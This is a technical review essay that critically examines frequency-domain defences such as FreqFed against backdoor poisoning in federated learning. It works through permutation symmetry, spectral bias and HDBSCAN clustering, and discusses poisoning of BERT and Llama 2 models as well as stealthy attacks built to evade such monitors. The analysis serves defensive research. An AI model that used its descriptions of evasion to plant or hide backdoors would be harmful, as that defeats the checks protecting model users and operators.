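Older work applies the DCT to whole weight matrices that contain no filters. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space* (2010), Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber put all the weights of a small recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back into each other, into a single matrix. They set a few low-frequency coefficients, made the rest zero, inverted the transform to get the weights, and tested the network on a control task. A program tried all the short codes for the coefficients in order until one produced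 a network that succeeded.

Some of the codes were very short. The program found a one-neuron network with two coefficients on its eighth attempt at the simplest task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. In another task, an agent saw a signal at the start of a corridor and had to remember it until it reached a junction at the far end. Ten coefficients were enough for a seven-neuron network that solved this task in corridors of 5, 50 and 1,000 rooms. With three inputs and a constant per neuron, that network has 7 × 11 = 77 weights.

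Koutník and colleagues also compared random search over coefficients with random search over weights, on the simplest pole task with a network of six weights. Searching over weights found a solution within 100 attempts 24% of the time, while searching over two or three coefficients did so more than 90% of the time. One coefficient never worked, since it makes all the weights equal, and five or six coefficients did worse than searching over weights. On a harder pole task, the shortest code used five coefficients for five weights, so it provided no compression.

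This shows that smooth solutions exist for some small problems, but it doesn't prove that good weight matrices are smooth in general. The search considers only smooth matrices at first, and each neuron can take on whatever function fits its position in such a matrix. Ordinary training doesn't favor smooth matrices in this way. Koutník and colleagues only call it "plausible", by analogy with images and sound, that useful weight matrices have most of their energy at low frequencies.

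Later papers applied the encoding to larger problems. Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012), in *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, aimed at networks with very many inputs, such as raw video, where a direct search over weights has too many dimensions. Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space*, encoded the weight matrices of language models that predict text one character at a time. In both cases the researchers built in the cosine form, so the results don't show what the spectrum of a normally trained model looks like.

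### Neurons have no natural order

In a fully connected layer, two weights are adjacent because two neurons have consecutive numbers. The numbers mean nothing, and it is possible to show this exactly. Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$y = V\,\phi(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ produce the inputs to the hidden neurons, $\phi$ is the non-linear function, and $V$ combines the results. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which puts a list in a different order. Reorder the hidden neurons and take their connections along: replace $W$ with $PW$, $b$ with $Pb$, and $V$ with $VP^\top$. Since $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, $\phi(Pz) = P\phi(z)$, and so

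$$VP^\top \phi(PWx + Pb) = VP^\top P\,\phi(Wx + b) = V\phi(Wx + b)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so if one has a backdoor, the other has it too, with the same trigger. For a layer of 512 hidden neurons there are 512! such networks, a number with 1,167 digits.

They do not have the same spectrum. Suppose there are four hidden neurons and one input, with weights (4, 3, 2, 1), and somebody renumbers the neurons so that the weights read (4, 1, 3, 2). The flat wave holds 25 units of energy either way. This is how the other 5 units divide:

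| Order of the neurons | Slowest non-flat wave | Middle wave | Fastest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| (4, 1, 3, 2) | 11.7% | 20.0% | 68.3% |

Reordering has turned a textbook low-frequency signal into a mostly high-frequency one without changing what the network does. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, each of the three non-flat waves holds exactly one third of their combined energy. For any list, the non-flat waves have equal energy on average, because in a random order every pair of positions has the same covariance.

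Training does not sort the hidden neurons of a fully connected layer into a meaningful order. The starting weights are normally independent random draws, so every order of the neurons is equally likely at the start. Gradient descent updates all the neurons by the same rule, so if two starting networks differ only in the order of their hidden neurons and are trained on the same batches, the trained networks also differ only in that order. Every order is therefore still equally likely after training, and the layer's spectrum along its hidden-neuron axis, averaged over random starts, is flat except at frequency zero.

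The exception is real but narrow. Reordering the rows of $W$ changes its coefficient matrix from $D$ to

$$D' = (C P C^\top)\,D$$

which mixes the vertical frequencies with one another. Only the top row of $D$, where the vertical frequency is zero, always survives, because the sum of a column does not depend on the order of its entries. Along an axis of hidden neurons, then, zero is the only frequency with a meaning of its own.

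This also undercuts Huang and Yang's reason for expecting gradients to be low-frequency, which is that loss landscapes are smooth. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, and it is smooth if a small change in the weights changes its slope only slightly. Renumbering the weights relabels the landscape's axes and leaves it exactly as smooth. But it can move a gradient's energy from the slow waves to the fast ones, as it did for the four numbers above.

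Convolutional layers have the same problem because the order of their channels is as arbitrary as that of hidden neurons. Such a layer holds a separate small filter for every pair of input and output channels. FreshNets avoids the problem by transforming each filter separately, so reordering the channels moves the filters without changing their spectra.

Attention layers, which language models use to relate the words of a text to each other, have even more freedom. An attention head scores a pair of word vectors $x_s$ and $x_t$ by means of a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$:

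$$\text{score} = x_s W_Q W_K^\top x_t^\top$$

Multiplying a head's query and key matrices on the right by any matrix $R$ with $RR^\top = I$ leaves its attention scores unchanged, because $R$ cancels. One such matrix is $C^\top$, the transposed cosine matrix, which turns the query matrix into its cosine transform along the head's internal axis. The new version's weights are the old version's cosine coefficients, so it makes little sense to ask which version has the "real" spectrum. Models with rotary position encoding are a partial exception. They mark each token's position by rotating pairs of these internal dimensions at speeds that change steadily from one pair to the next, which gives the axis an order.

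Going through the main types of layer, the reading that works for photographs holds in few places:

| Weights | What is next to what | Do slow waves mean broad structure? |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, 3 by 3 or larger | Weights for adjacent points in the image | Yes |
| First fully connected layer, fed with pixels | Pixels on one axis, hidden neurons on the other | Along the pixel axis only |
| Middle fully connected layer | Hidden neurons on both axes | No |
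| Last layer of a classifier | Hidden neurons, and classes in some listed order | No, unless the classes have a natural order |
| Queries and keys in attention | Internal dimensions of a head | No, with rotary encoding a partial exception |
| Whole model packed into a square | Whatever the packing puts together | Hardly ever |

The classes of CIFAR-10, for example, are in alphabetical order, so a low-frequency wave along the class axis contrasts airplanes and automobiles with ships and trucks. Even the pixel axis preserves only part of the image's spatial order, because the software flattens the image row by row, which separates vertically adjacent pixels.

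### How much concentration would count

The claim that most of the energy lies at low frequencies needs a baseline. For independent random weights with mean zero, the expected share of energy in the low-frequency triangle equals the triangle's share of the coefficients, which is 12.6% in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. A freshly initialised network is close to this case.

For a million independent, normally distributed weights, the standard deviation of the triangle's share is about 0.05 percentage points. A measured share of 13% would therefore be about nine standard deviations above the baseline. Any statistical test would flag it, even though 87% of the energy would still lie outside the triangle. To say that "most" of the energy is inside, the share must be above 50%, which is four times the baseline.

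Suppose the correlation between weights fades with distance in the way the inventors of the DCT assumed, by the same factor at every step across or down the matrix. The triangle then reaches half of the energy when adjacent weights have a correlation slightly over 0.5. That correlation would be modest for neighbouring pixels in a photograph, but very surprising for weights from two hidden neurons with consecutive numbers.

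Smooth filters are the most likely to give the triangle a high share of the energy, but packing loses much of their smoothness. Suppose every 3 by 3 filter in a layer consists of nine equal weights, which makes it as smooth as possible, but different filters are unrelated. Packing them row by row into a large square turns each filter into a run of nine equal entries, with unrelated numbers above and below. The triangle's expected share is then about 41%. Longer runs would raise it, but never much beyond 50%, because unrelated rows spread the energy evenly over all the vertical frequencies, and the triangle contains only half of those even at zero horizontal frequency.

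Real filters are less smooth than that, and packing disrupts some kinds of smoothness. For example, a filter with 1, 2, 3 in each of its three rows rises gently from left to right, but packing turns it into the sawtooth 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.

Normalisation layers can also produce a high share of low-frequency energy. Many image networks contain these layers, which rescale the numbers that pass between the other layers, with one scale factor per channel. Software usually starts all of these factors at 1. In a packed matrix they form long runs of similar positive numbers, often much larger than the weights around them, and such runs put a good part of their energy into the low frequencies. It is therefore worth measuring the spectrum of a whole packed model with and without these factors before drawing conclusions about what the model has learned.

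### Clients that share a starting model

A server can still compare clients' coefficients even though the order of the neurons is arbitrary, because every client uses the same order. Each client starts the round from the same global model, so neuron 17 of a given layer begins with the same function in every copy, and a short period of training usually changes that function little. The server can therefore check whether one client's value for a particular coefficient differs unusually from the others.

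Clients' spectra can be comparable even if the frequencies have no meaning. Suppose the server shuffles the positions of all the weights, using the same random order for every client, before applying the transform. Each "low-frequency" coefficient is then a weighted sum of weights from random places in the network, and nobody would call it global structure. The server can still compare clients entry by entry. If the defence rejected the same clients after the shuffle, the frequencies would only have determined which weighted sums to compare. Fereidooni and colleagues do not report such a control, which would take very little computation.

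The defence was tested on image networks, but also on a word-prediction model and a network-traffic model, both built from recurrent layers and a linear output layer. It brought the attack success rate to zero on both of these models. Neither has image filters, so the smoothness that Chen and colleagues found cannot be what separates honest clients from malicious ones there.

The order of the neurons also determines the frequency at which a given change shows up, because the spectrum of a single spike depends on its position. Suppose a backdoor works mainly by strengthening one connection of one hidden neuron. In a list of only four weights, whether the change looks low-frequency or high-frequency depends on the neuron's position, which in turn depends on the random initialization. In a long list, most positions spread the energy almost evenly across frequencies, so the change looks neither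 low-frequency nor high-frequency.

A defender needs to know which frequencies contain the differences between clients' updates, which they can't learn from where most of the energy in the weights lies. Each client's coefficients are the sum of those of the shared global model $G$, which are identical for all clients, and those of the client's own update. If the update is one fiftieth as long as the weight vector, it has only 1/2,500 as much energy, so any statement about where "most of the energy" lies describes $G$. Even if $G$ had 90% of its energy in the triangle, the differences between updates could be spread evenly over all frequencies or lie mainly outside the triangle.

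Huang and Yang followed 50 clean and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds and recorded the frequencies at which each client's gradient had high energy. With an older attack that was not designed to avoid detection, the two groups differed at frequencies scattered across the spectrum. With a stealthy attack that aligns its gradients with honest ones, the malicious clients' gradients tended to have high energy in a middle band of frequencies. This does not fit well with the expectation of Fereidooni and colleagues that malicious updates stand out at low frequencies.

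Huang and Yang argue that the attack's traces appear in the middle frequencies because a stealthy attacker has to imitate honest clients at low frequencies and avoid conspicuous disturbances at high ones. That may be right, but the attack they describe aligns gradients as plain lists of numbers, without using frequencies, so it is unclear why its traces would be confined to a frequency band. They also apply the transform to the flattened gradient, where the position of any band depends partly on how the neurons are numbered. Repeating the measurement from several random initializations would show whether the band stays in place. If it moves, a defender could still use it to compare clients within one training run, but not to detect backdoors in other models.

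## Frequency of the weights, of the learned function and of the trigger

Fereidooni and colleagues' second reason for looking at low frequencies is that neural networks learn the low frequencies of a target function first and the high ones later. They take this as a hint that a backdoor will show in the low frequencies of the weights. Good experiments support the claim about learning, but they measured the frequencies of functions, so a conclusion about weights still requires a link from functions to weights.

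### Four meanings of "frequency"

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of frequency that can be confused. Image frequency describes how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Response frequency, which the paper studies, describes how fast a network's output changes as its input values change. For example, a network that reads digits of 28 by 28 pixels computes a function of 784 brightness values. Its response frequency along the first value depends on how the output changes as the first pixel gets brighter. If the function has strong high frequencies, a tiny change in brightness can change the network's answer.

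The literature on weights adds two more meanings:

| Frequency or spectrum of | What varies | Along what |
|---|---|---|
| The weight array | The size of a weight | Its position in the array |
| The learned function | The network's output | The values of the input |
| The trigger | Brightness, or air pressure in a sound | Position in the image, or time |
| The singular values | Nothing oscillates | – |

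The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers often call them the matrix's spectrum, and the largest one its spectral norm, but they are unrelated to wave frequencies. The orthonormal cosine transform doesn't change them, because multiplying by $C$ and $C^\top$ only rotates or reflects the directions. The earlier 2 by 2 example, with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and coefficients 5, 1, 2, 0, has singular values of about 5.46 and 0.37 both before and after the transform.

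A small network shows how far the first two meanings can come apart. It has one input $x$, four hidden neurons and the non-linear function $r(z) = \max(0, z)$, known as ReLU:

$$f(x) = 4\,r(x) - 8\,r(x - \tfrac14) + 8\,r(x - \tfrac12) - 8\,r(x - \tfrac34)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the network's output rises to 1, falls to 0, rises to 1 and falls to 0 again. The output weights are (4, −8, 8, −8), and their highest-frequency cosine component holds 90% of their energy. Renumbering the neurons can reorder the weights to (8, 4, −8, −8) without changing the function the network computes, but the lowest-frequency non-constant component then holds 90% of the energy.

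The learned function's frequency can also change while the weights' frequency stays the same. The four input weights are all 1, so all their energy is at frequency zero. If they all become 10, their energy is still all at frequency zero, but the network now computes $f(10x)$, whose zigzag has ten times the frequency.

### What networks learn first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. Every 100 training steps, they computed the Fourier transform of the network's output over 200 evenly spaced inputs. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave in the target was ten times as strong as the lowest. For functions of one input, *The Convergence Rate of Neural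 Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles should take about 100 times as long to learn as one with 5.

Real images have too many dimensions for a full Fourier transform, so Xu and colleagues used a filter instead. They split the label $y_i$ of each image $x_i$ into a slow part and a remainder. The slow part is an average over all images, in which similar images count more:

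$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, G(x_i - x_j)}{\sum_j G(x_i - x_j)}, \qquad G(z) = e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2 / 2\delta}$$

The high-frequency part is $y_i - y_i^{\text{low}}$, and $\delta$ sets the boundary between the low and high frequencies. They split the network's outputs in the same way and tracked the error of each part during training. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and the much larger VGG16, the error fell much faster in the low-frequency part than in the high-frequency part.

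Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, also found the bias in modern image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection. However, changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies close to the examples of each class.

Theorists have stated the effect in more general terms. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) writes the gap between the network's function after $\ell$ steps, $f^\ell$, and the function $f^*$ that best fits the data as

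$$f^\ell - f^* = \sum_i \alpha_i^\ell\, \phi_i$$

where the $\phi_i$ are fixed functions of the input, ordered from slow to fast. Spectral bias means that $\alpha_i^\ell$ shrinks faster for the slow ones. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove a result of this kind for very wide networks, with a separate rate of learning for each such function. The index $i$ in these results counts functions of the input and has no connection with the position of a weight in an array.

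Rahaman and colleagues report two findings about weights. One is that shifting a trained network's weights in random directions disrupted the high frequencies of its function much more than the low ones. But a random direction isn't biased toward any frequency of the weight array, so this finding would hold however the neurons were numbered.

Their other finding concerns the size of the weights. The high frequencies of a ReLU network are limited by its Lipschitz constant $L_f$, the steepest rate at which the output can change with the input, and this is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms:

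$$L_f \le \prod_k \lVert W^{(k)} \rVert$$

The spectral norms grew during training as the network fitted higher-frequency waves. So the frequency of the learned function is linked to the singular values of the weights, but a cosine transform of each layer's matrix leaves those values unchanged.

### The missing step

Fereidooni and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Most of the energy in a model's weights is at low frequencies.
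2. Networks fit the low frequencies of a target function before the high ones.
3. A backdoor makes the model learn an artificial correlation, which adds a pattern to the weights.
4. This pattern shifts the energy of the weights towards certain frequencies.
5. Malicious updates therefore differ from benign ones in their low-frequency components.

The evidence for the first premise is weak, as the previous section explained. The third premise is true, because two models with the same architecture can behave differently only if their weights differ. The fourth is nearly always true, because almost any change to the weights alters how energy is distributed across frequencies, but it does not establish which frequencies gain energy.

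The conclusion holds only if those frequencies are the low ones. The second premise supports this only if functions that vary slowly over their inputs come from weights that vary slowly over their indices. Nobody has shown this, and the zigzag network is a counterexample to the general rule. The argument also requires the backdoor to be a low-frequency function, which doesn't follow from the order of learning. Honest clients also learn low frequencies first, so the order alone doesn't distinguish them from malicious ones.

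Fereidooni and colleagues present the two observations as encouragement to look at low frequencies and don't claim a proof. Their experiment with an attacker who overwrites his model's low frequencies with benign values also comes close to testing the missing step. The attacker did this after each epoch of training (one pass through the data) to push the backdoor into the high frequencies. The attack success rate was 0% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, even with no defence.

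This is the best evidence for their view. If a backdoor's changes were spread evenly over all frequencies, each replacement would remove only about an eighth of their energy, and it is hard to see why that would stop the attack. But the replacement also splices coefficients from one model into another, which could break either model's function. The global digit classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was 83.9%, compared with 96.8% without the attack, so the splice may well have done some damage. The obvious control is to replace an equal number of randomly chosen coefficients. If that also removed the backdoor, the effect would not depend on replacing low frequencies in particular.

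### A low-pitched trigger

The gap is easiest to see in a passage about speaker verification, where a network checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. Fereidooni and colleagues adapted an attack that hides its trigger in the low-frequency part of the recording, and their defence removed the backdoor. They explain that, as the model converges, the poisoned recordings become clearly different from benign ones in the low-frequency range "after converting the model weights into the frequency domain". In this explanation, "low frequency" refers to both pitch in the recording and slow change from one weight to the next across a packed array of about 12 million weights.

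Speaker-verification networks commonly receive sound as a list of energies, one for each band of pitch. Suppose there are 40 bands, ordered from lowest to highest, and the model learns the trigger by strengthening one neuron's weight on the lowest band. This puts a spike at the start of that neuron's list of weights. The trigger's low pitch determines where the spike is, but indicates little about how fast the weights vary along the list. The slower half of the cosine waves holds 81% of the spike's energy. If the trigger is in the fourth band, which is still low, the share drops to 44%.

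A trigger in the highest band gives 81% again. Reversing a list of $N$ numbers replaces position $n$ with $N-1-n$, and each cosine only changes by a sign:

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(2(N-1-n)+1)}{2N}\right) = (-1)^k \cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(2n+1)}{2N}\right)$$

Squaring removes the sign, so strengthening the weight for the lowest-pitched band produces exactly the same energy at every frequency in this list as strengthening the weight for the highest-pitched band. A defender therefore could not tell from these energies which trigger was low-pitched.

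The explanation would make more sense for a network that slides filters along the raw sound wave. Adjacent weights then multiply successive audio samples, and a filter that responds to a low tone has weights that form a low-frequency wave. This is the audio equivalent of the smooth image filters discussed earlier, and it applies only to the first layer.

Another experiment by Fereidooni and colleagues suggests that the trigger's frequency doesn't matter much. They tested an image attack whose triggers are spread evenly over all frequencies. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on about 97% of triggered images. Their method reduced that rate to zero, as it did for the attack that used low-pitched sounds.

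### Triggers in images are mostly high-frequency

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) applied the two-dimensional DCT to images with eight kinds of trigger, including white squares, watermarks, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the photo, nearly invisible perturbations and faces altered by a generative network. Every trigger added a conspicuous amount of high-frequency energy, which photographs normally have little of. If backdoors were visible in the weights because their triggers were low-frequency, the method should therefore struggle with ordinary image triggers.

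Triggers add high frequencies to an image for different reasons. A small patch has sharp edges, which give it a broad spectrum, and because the DCT is linear, this spectrum is added to that of the rest of the picture. Blending two unrelated photos makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Generative networks enlarge small images as they work, which leaves high-frequency traces.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect triggered images from their cosine coefficients. The training data contained clean images and images with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends, but none with the real triggers. The classifier detected 98.5% of triggered images on average. For the white square on CIFAR-10, it detected 90.5%, while a detector trained on the pixels detected 1.4%. The coefficients contain the same information as the pixels, so the improvement must come from the cosine form making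 the pattern easier to learn.

The detector was less reliable on new data. After training on CIFAR-10, it still caught 99.6% of German traffic-sign images with the white square, but its overall accuracy was only 68.2%. Since half of the test images were clean, it must have wrongly rejected about 63% of those. Further training on 200 traffic-sign images fixed most of this, although the detection rate for blended images fell from 96% to 46%.

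An attacker can also avoid the high-frequency traces, so a trigger's frequency is partly the attacker's choice. Simply filtering out a trigger's high frequencies made the attack too weak, but Zeng and colleagues used optimisation to find smooth triggers that worked.

A federated server can't use any of this directly, because it never receives the images. But it is evidence against a simple link between the frequency of a trigger and the frequency of the weights. Pixel patches have strong high frequencies, yet Fereidooni and colleagues report that comparing low-frequency coefficients of the weights also stops attacks that use them. If a high-frequency trigger changed the image filters, one would expect the change at high frequencies, because a filter that responds to sharp edges has sharp changes in its weights.

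### Backdoors as simple functions

The argument is better if it starts from the function the network learns. With a typical backdoor, the model gives the same answer to every input that contains the trigger. This rule is much simpler than one that separates positive film reviews from negative ones, so networks should learn it faster.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge film reviews, some of which contained a trigger, either a rare string such as "cf" or a whole sentence. They then applied the filter of Xu and colleagues separately to the model's outputs on clean and on triggered reviews. Throughout training, the low-frequency part accounted for nearly all of the output on triggered reviews, and the high-frequency share was typically about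 a hundred times smaller than on clean reviews. The model also learned the backdoor considerably faster than it learned to judge clean reviews.

A backdoor with one target label will look low-frequency in this measurement as soon as the model has learned it, whatever the trigger. All the triggered reviews have the same target label, and if every $y_j$ in the filter formula equals $c$, the average is also $c$ and the high-frequency part is exactly zero.

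The measurement also leaves out the change in output when the trigger is added to a clean input. In the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked, one bright pixel was enough to change the answer. High response frequency means just this, a large change in output from a small change in input. So the backdoor is simple among triggered inputs but abrupt at the boundary between clean and triggered inputs. This objection doesn't affect the separate observation of faster learning.

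Wu and colleagues built a defence on these findings, called MuScleLoRA, for someone who trains a model on data that may be poisoned. It freezes the language model and trains only small added matrices, a technique known as low-rank adaptation or LoRA. This leaves less spare capacity for a backdoor. In one layer, the method also rescales the inputs to these matrices by several factors, so that the faster-varying clean task becomes easier to learn. Finally, it steers each training step with the gradient $g_c$ from a few dozen clean examples, replacing the ordinary gradient $g$ with

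$$g_a = \frac{|g \cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c$$

which always points in the clean direction, and mixes some of $g$ back in as training proceeds. The average attack success rate fell below 15% on several datasets, with models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. MuScleLoRA never applies a cosine transform to weights and doesn't compare models, so its success is no evidence for the low-frequency triangle. The clean examples may also deserve a good part of the credit.

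Two later methods do use the DCT, on per-sample gradients. A per-sample gradient is the change in the weights computed from a single training example. GraCeFul (Wu and other colleagues, 2025) transforms the gradients of a language model's output layer and clusters them to find poisoned examples. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GraCeFul and extends the idea to federated learning. In its scenario, every client is honest, but some have unknowingly collected poisoned data from users.

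Before training starts, each client in ProtegoFed computes a gradient of 16,384 numbers for each example, taken with respect to a LoRA matrix in the model's last layer. It applies the two-dimensional DCT to each gradient, reduces the result to two dimensions with UMAP, and clusters the examples. The client then averages the full set of DCT coefficients over its largest cluster and sends this average to the server. The server clusters the clients' averages and sends back the centre of the largest group, and each client keeps only the examples that cluster with this centre.

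In the main tests, 25 clients trained a model to answer questions, and 10% of each client's data was poisoned. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. GraCeFul, which each client ran alone, did equally well on one of the four datasets, with no successful attacks. On another it found 68% to 83% of the poisoned examples, and 30% to 80% of attacks still succeeded.

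These are strong results for gradients, but they don't show that low frequencies matter. ProtegoFed keeps every coefficient and uses an orthonormal DCT, which preserves all distances and angles. Clustering the untransformed gradients should therefore give practically the same groups, apart from rounding and the randomness in UMAP. Zhao and colleagues don't report a run without the DCT.

The gradients do supply a more plausible link between a backdoor and the weights. In plain gradient descent, a client's update is the sum of its training steps, so by linearity

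$$\mathrm{DCT}(W - G) = -\eta \sum_t \mathrm{DCT}(g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the average gradient of the batch at step $t$. Poisoned examples share one target output, so their gradients probably point in similar directions and add up, while those of varied clean examples partly cancel. A client that trains on many poisoned examples would then send an update with an unusual direction. That could explain why comparing clients works, even if the direction has no preference for low frequencies. With energy spread evenly over all coefficients, the triangle would still hold about an eighth of it, which may be enough to separate the clients.

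One test by Zhao and colleagues fits this account. They made a single trigger lead to four different outputs, intending to give the backdoor a higher frequency. ProtegoFed then found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but this could also be because four targets make the gradients less alike. The attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time before any defence.

It is less clear whether the signal survives in a whole model, because it depends heavily on the layer. On one dataset, ProtegoFed found all the poisoned examples using gradients from the last layer, 82% using those from a middle layer and 28% using those from the first. A transform of the whole packed model mixes these layers, and the less informative ones could dilute the signal.

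## FreqFed: comparing each client with the majority

FreqFed requires only that honest clients form the largest group in each round and that malicious clients differ from them in the low-frequency coefficients. It does not need a description of what a backdoored model's coefficients look like.

### One round of the algorithm

The server sends the global model $G_t$ to $K$ clients, and client $i$ sends back its trained weights $W_i$. The server then does the following:

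1. It applies the two-dimensional DCT to each client's weights, which gives a square matrix of coefficients $V_i$.
2. It copies the low-frequency triangle of $V_i$ into a list $F_i$.
3. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of lists.
4. It passes the distances to a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, which sorts the clients into groups.
5. It averages the models in the largest group and discards the others.

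The cosine distance depends only on the angle between two lists:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{F_i \cdot F_j}{\lVert F_i \rVert\, \lVert F_j \rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two lists is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. For the models that Fereidooni and colleagues tested, each list would have between about 8,400 and 2.5 million entries.

If $B$ is the largest group and $L$ the number of clients in it, the next global model is

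$$G_{t+1} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i \in B} W_i$$

FreqFed averages the original weights of the accepted models, so their high frequencies are kept. Fereidooni and colleagues call this step federated averaging, but their algorithm counts every accepted client equally, not in proportion to the size of its data.

The algorithm keeps no record of the clients it rejects, so they can try again in the next round. In their conference talk, Fereidooni and colleagues mention that a server could ban them permanently.

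### How HDBSCAN forms the groups

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points and can leave outliers ungrouped. It doesn't require the number of groups in advance, which is useful here because the number of attackers is unknown. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes the version that Fereidooni and colleagues cite.

The algorithm first adjusts the distances. The core distance $\kappa(a)$ of a point is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, so it is large for isolated points. The adjusted distance between two points is

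$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\kappa(a),\, \kappa(b),\, d(a,b)\}$$

This moves isolated points further away and leaves dense groups unchanged. Without it, one stray point between two groups could merge them.

Next, the algorithm treats every pair of points as linked. It gradually lowers a threshold and cuts every link longer than the threshold, so the points separate into pieces. When a piece splits in two, the parts count as two new clusters if both have at least $m$ points. If one part is smaller, its points are treated as having dropped out of the cluster.

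Finally, the algorithm chooses the clusters that last longest as the threshold falls. It measures this by the stability

$$\sigma(C) = \sum_{p \in C} (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\text{distance}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ marks the threshold at which the cluster appeared and $\lambda_p$ the one at which point $p$ left it. Points outside every chosen cluster are noise. The guide to hdbscan, a Python library that implements the algorithm, gives them the label −1.

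### A round with five clients

Suppose each model has only four weights, in a 2 by 2 matrix. The global model has the weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and the coefficients 5, 1, 2, 0, as in the earlier example. Clients A, B and C are honest, while D and E are malicious.

| Client | Weights after training | DCT coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3, 2.9, 2.1, 1.1 | 5.2, 1.2, 2.0, 0.2 |
| B | 4.3, 3.1, 2.2, 1.0 | 5.3, 1.2, 2.1, 0 |
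| C | 4.2, 3.0, 2.3, 1.1 | 5.3, 1.2, 1.9, 0 |
| D | 4.0, 3.2, 2.0, 1.2 | 5.2, 0.8, 2.0, 0 |
| E | 4.1, 3.3, 2.0, 1.2 | 5.3, 0.8, 2.1, 0 |

With a side of 2, the triangle contains the first three coefficients, so the server drops the last one. These are the cosine distances between the remaining lists, multiplied by 10,000:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2.5 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
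| B | | 5.3 | 21.5 | 23.1 |
| C | | | 25.2 | 30.2 |
| D | | | | 0.5 |

Let $k = 1$ and $m = 2$. When the threshold falls below 21.5, the last link between {A, B, C} and {D, E} breaks, leaving two clusters. Each has a stability of about 36,000, compared with 2,300 for all five clients as one group, so HDBSCAN keeps the split. The server accepts A, B and C and averages their weights, which gives about 4.27, 3.00, 2.20 and 1.07.

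The result depends on the settings. With $k = 2$, the core distance of D is its distance to its second-nearest neighbour, B, and E also gets a large core distance. The threshold now separates E first and then D, each on its own. Neither is big enough to count as a cluster, so there is no real split. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, the library does not return a single cluster unless the user allows it, so all five clients are labelled −1, meaning noise. FreqFed's algorithm picks the most common label. If the code treats −1 like any other label, the server accepts all five clients, including D and E.

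The default minimum cluster size in hdbscan is 5, which would also make splitting five clients impossible. Fereidooni and colleagues do not report their settings. Given their results, they probably chose suitable ones, but anyone reproducing the defence has to guess them.

The same default may also cause problems in rounds without an attack. If a single cluster is not allowed, HDBSCAN either labels every client as noise or splits the honest clients into groups, and in the second case the server discards some of them for no reason. Fereidooni and colleagues report accuracy for FreqFed under attack and for plain averaging without an attack, but not for FreqFed without an attack, which is how most servers would run it most of the time.

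### Why full weights and updates give different distances

FreqFed transforms the full weights, although the paper often calls them updates. Using weights instead of updates changes the angles between clients, and the cosine distance depends only on those angles.

In the example, the low-frequency updates of A and D are (0.2, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, −0.2, 0). They are perpendicular, so their cosine distance is 1. The distance between their full weights is only 0.0024, because both consist mostly of the shared global model.

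Small distances are not a problem in themselves, since HDBSCAN finds the same groups if every distance shrinks by the same factor. The more important difference is in what the angle measures. Let $u$ and $v$ be the low-frequency parts of two short updates and $g$ that of the global model. Then

$$1 - \cos(g+u,\, g+v) \approx \frac{\lVert (u-v)_\perp \rVert^2}{2 \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

where $\perp$ marks the component perpendicular to $g$. So the cosine distance between full weights is close to an ordinary squared distance between updates, and it depends on their length as well as their direction. The cosine distance between the updates themselves ignores length completely.

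This can help the defence, because an attacker who enlarges his update to outweigh the honest ones becomes easier to spot. But it can also make an honest client look malicious. Suppose an honest sixth client's update has the same direction as A's but is five times as long, perhaps because the client trained for longer. Its distance from A is 0 when updates are compared, but 0.0054 when full weights are compared, which is twice that of the malicious client E. An implementation of FreqFed that follows the paper's text instead of its algorithm could therefore reject different clients.

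Using full weights can also cause rounding problems. If two clients' updates are perpendicular and each is one fiftieth as long as the weights, the cosine distance between the clients' full weights is about 0.0004. If each update is only one five-thousandth as long, as might happen late in training, the distance is about 0.00000004, which is too small for ordinary single-precision arithmetic to measure reliably.

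### The datasets and models

Fereidooni and colleagues tested the defence on nine datasets:

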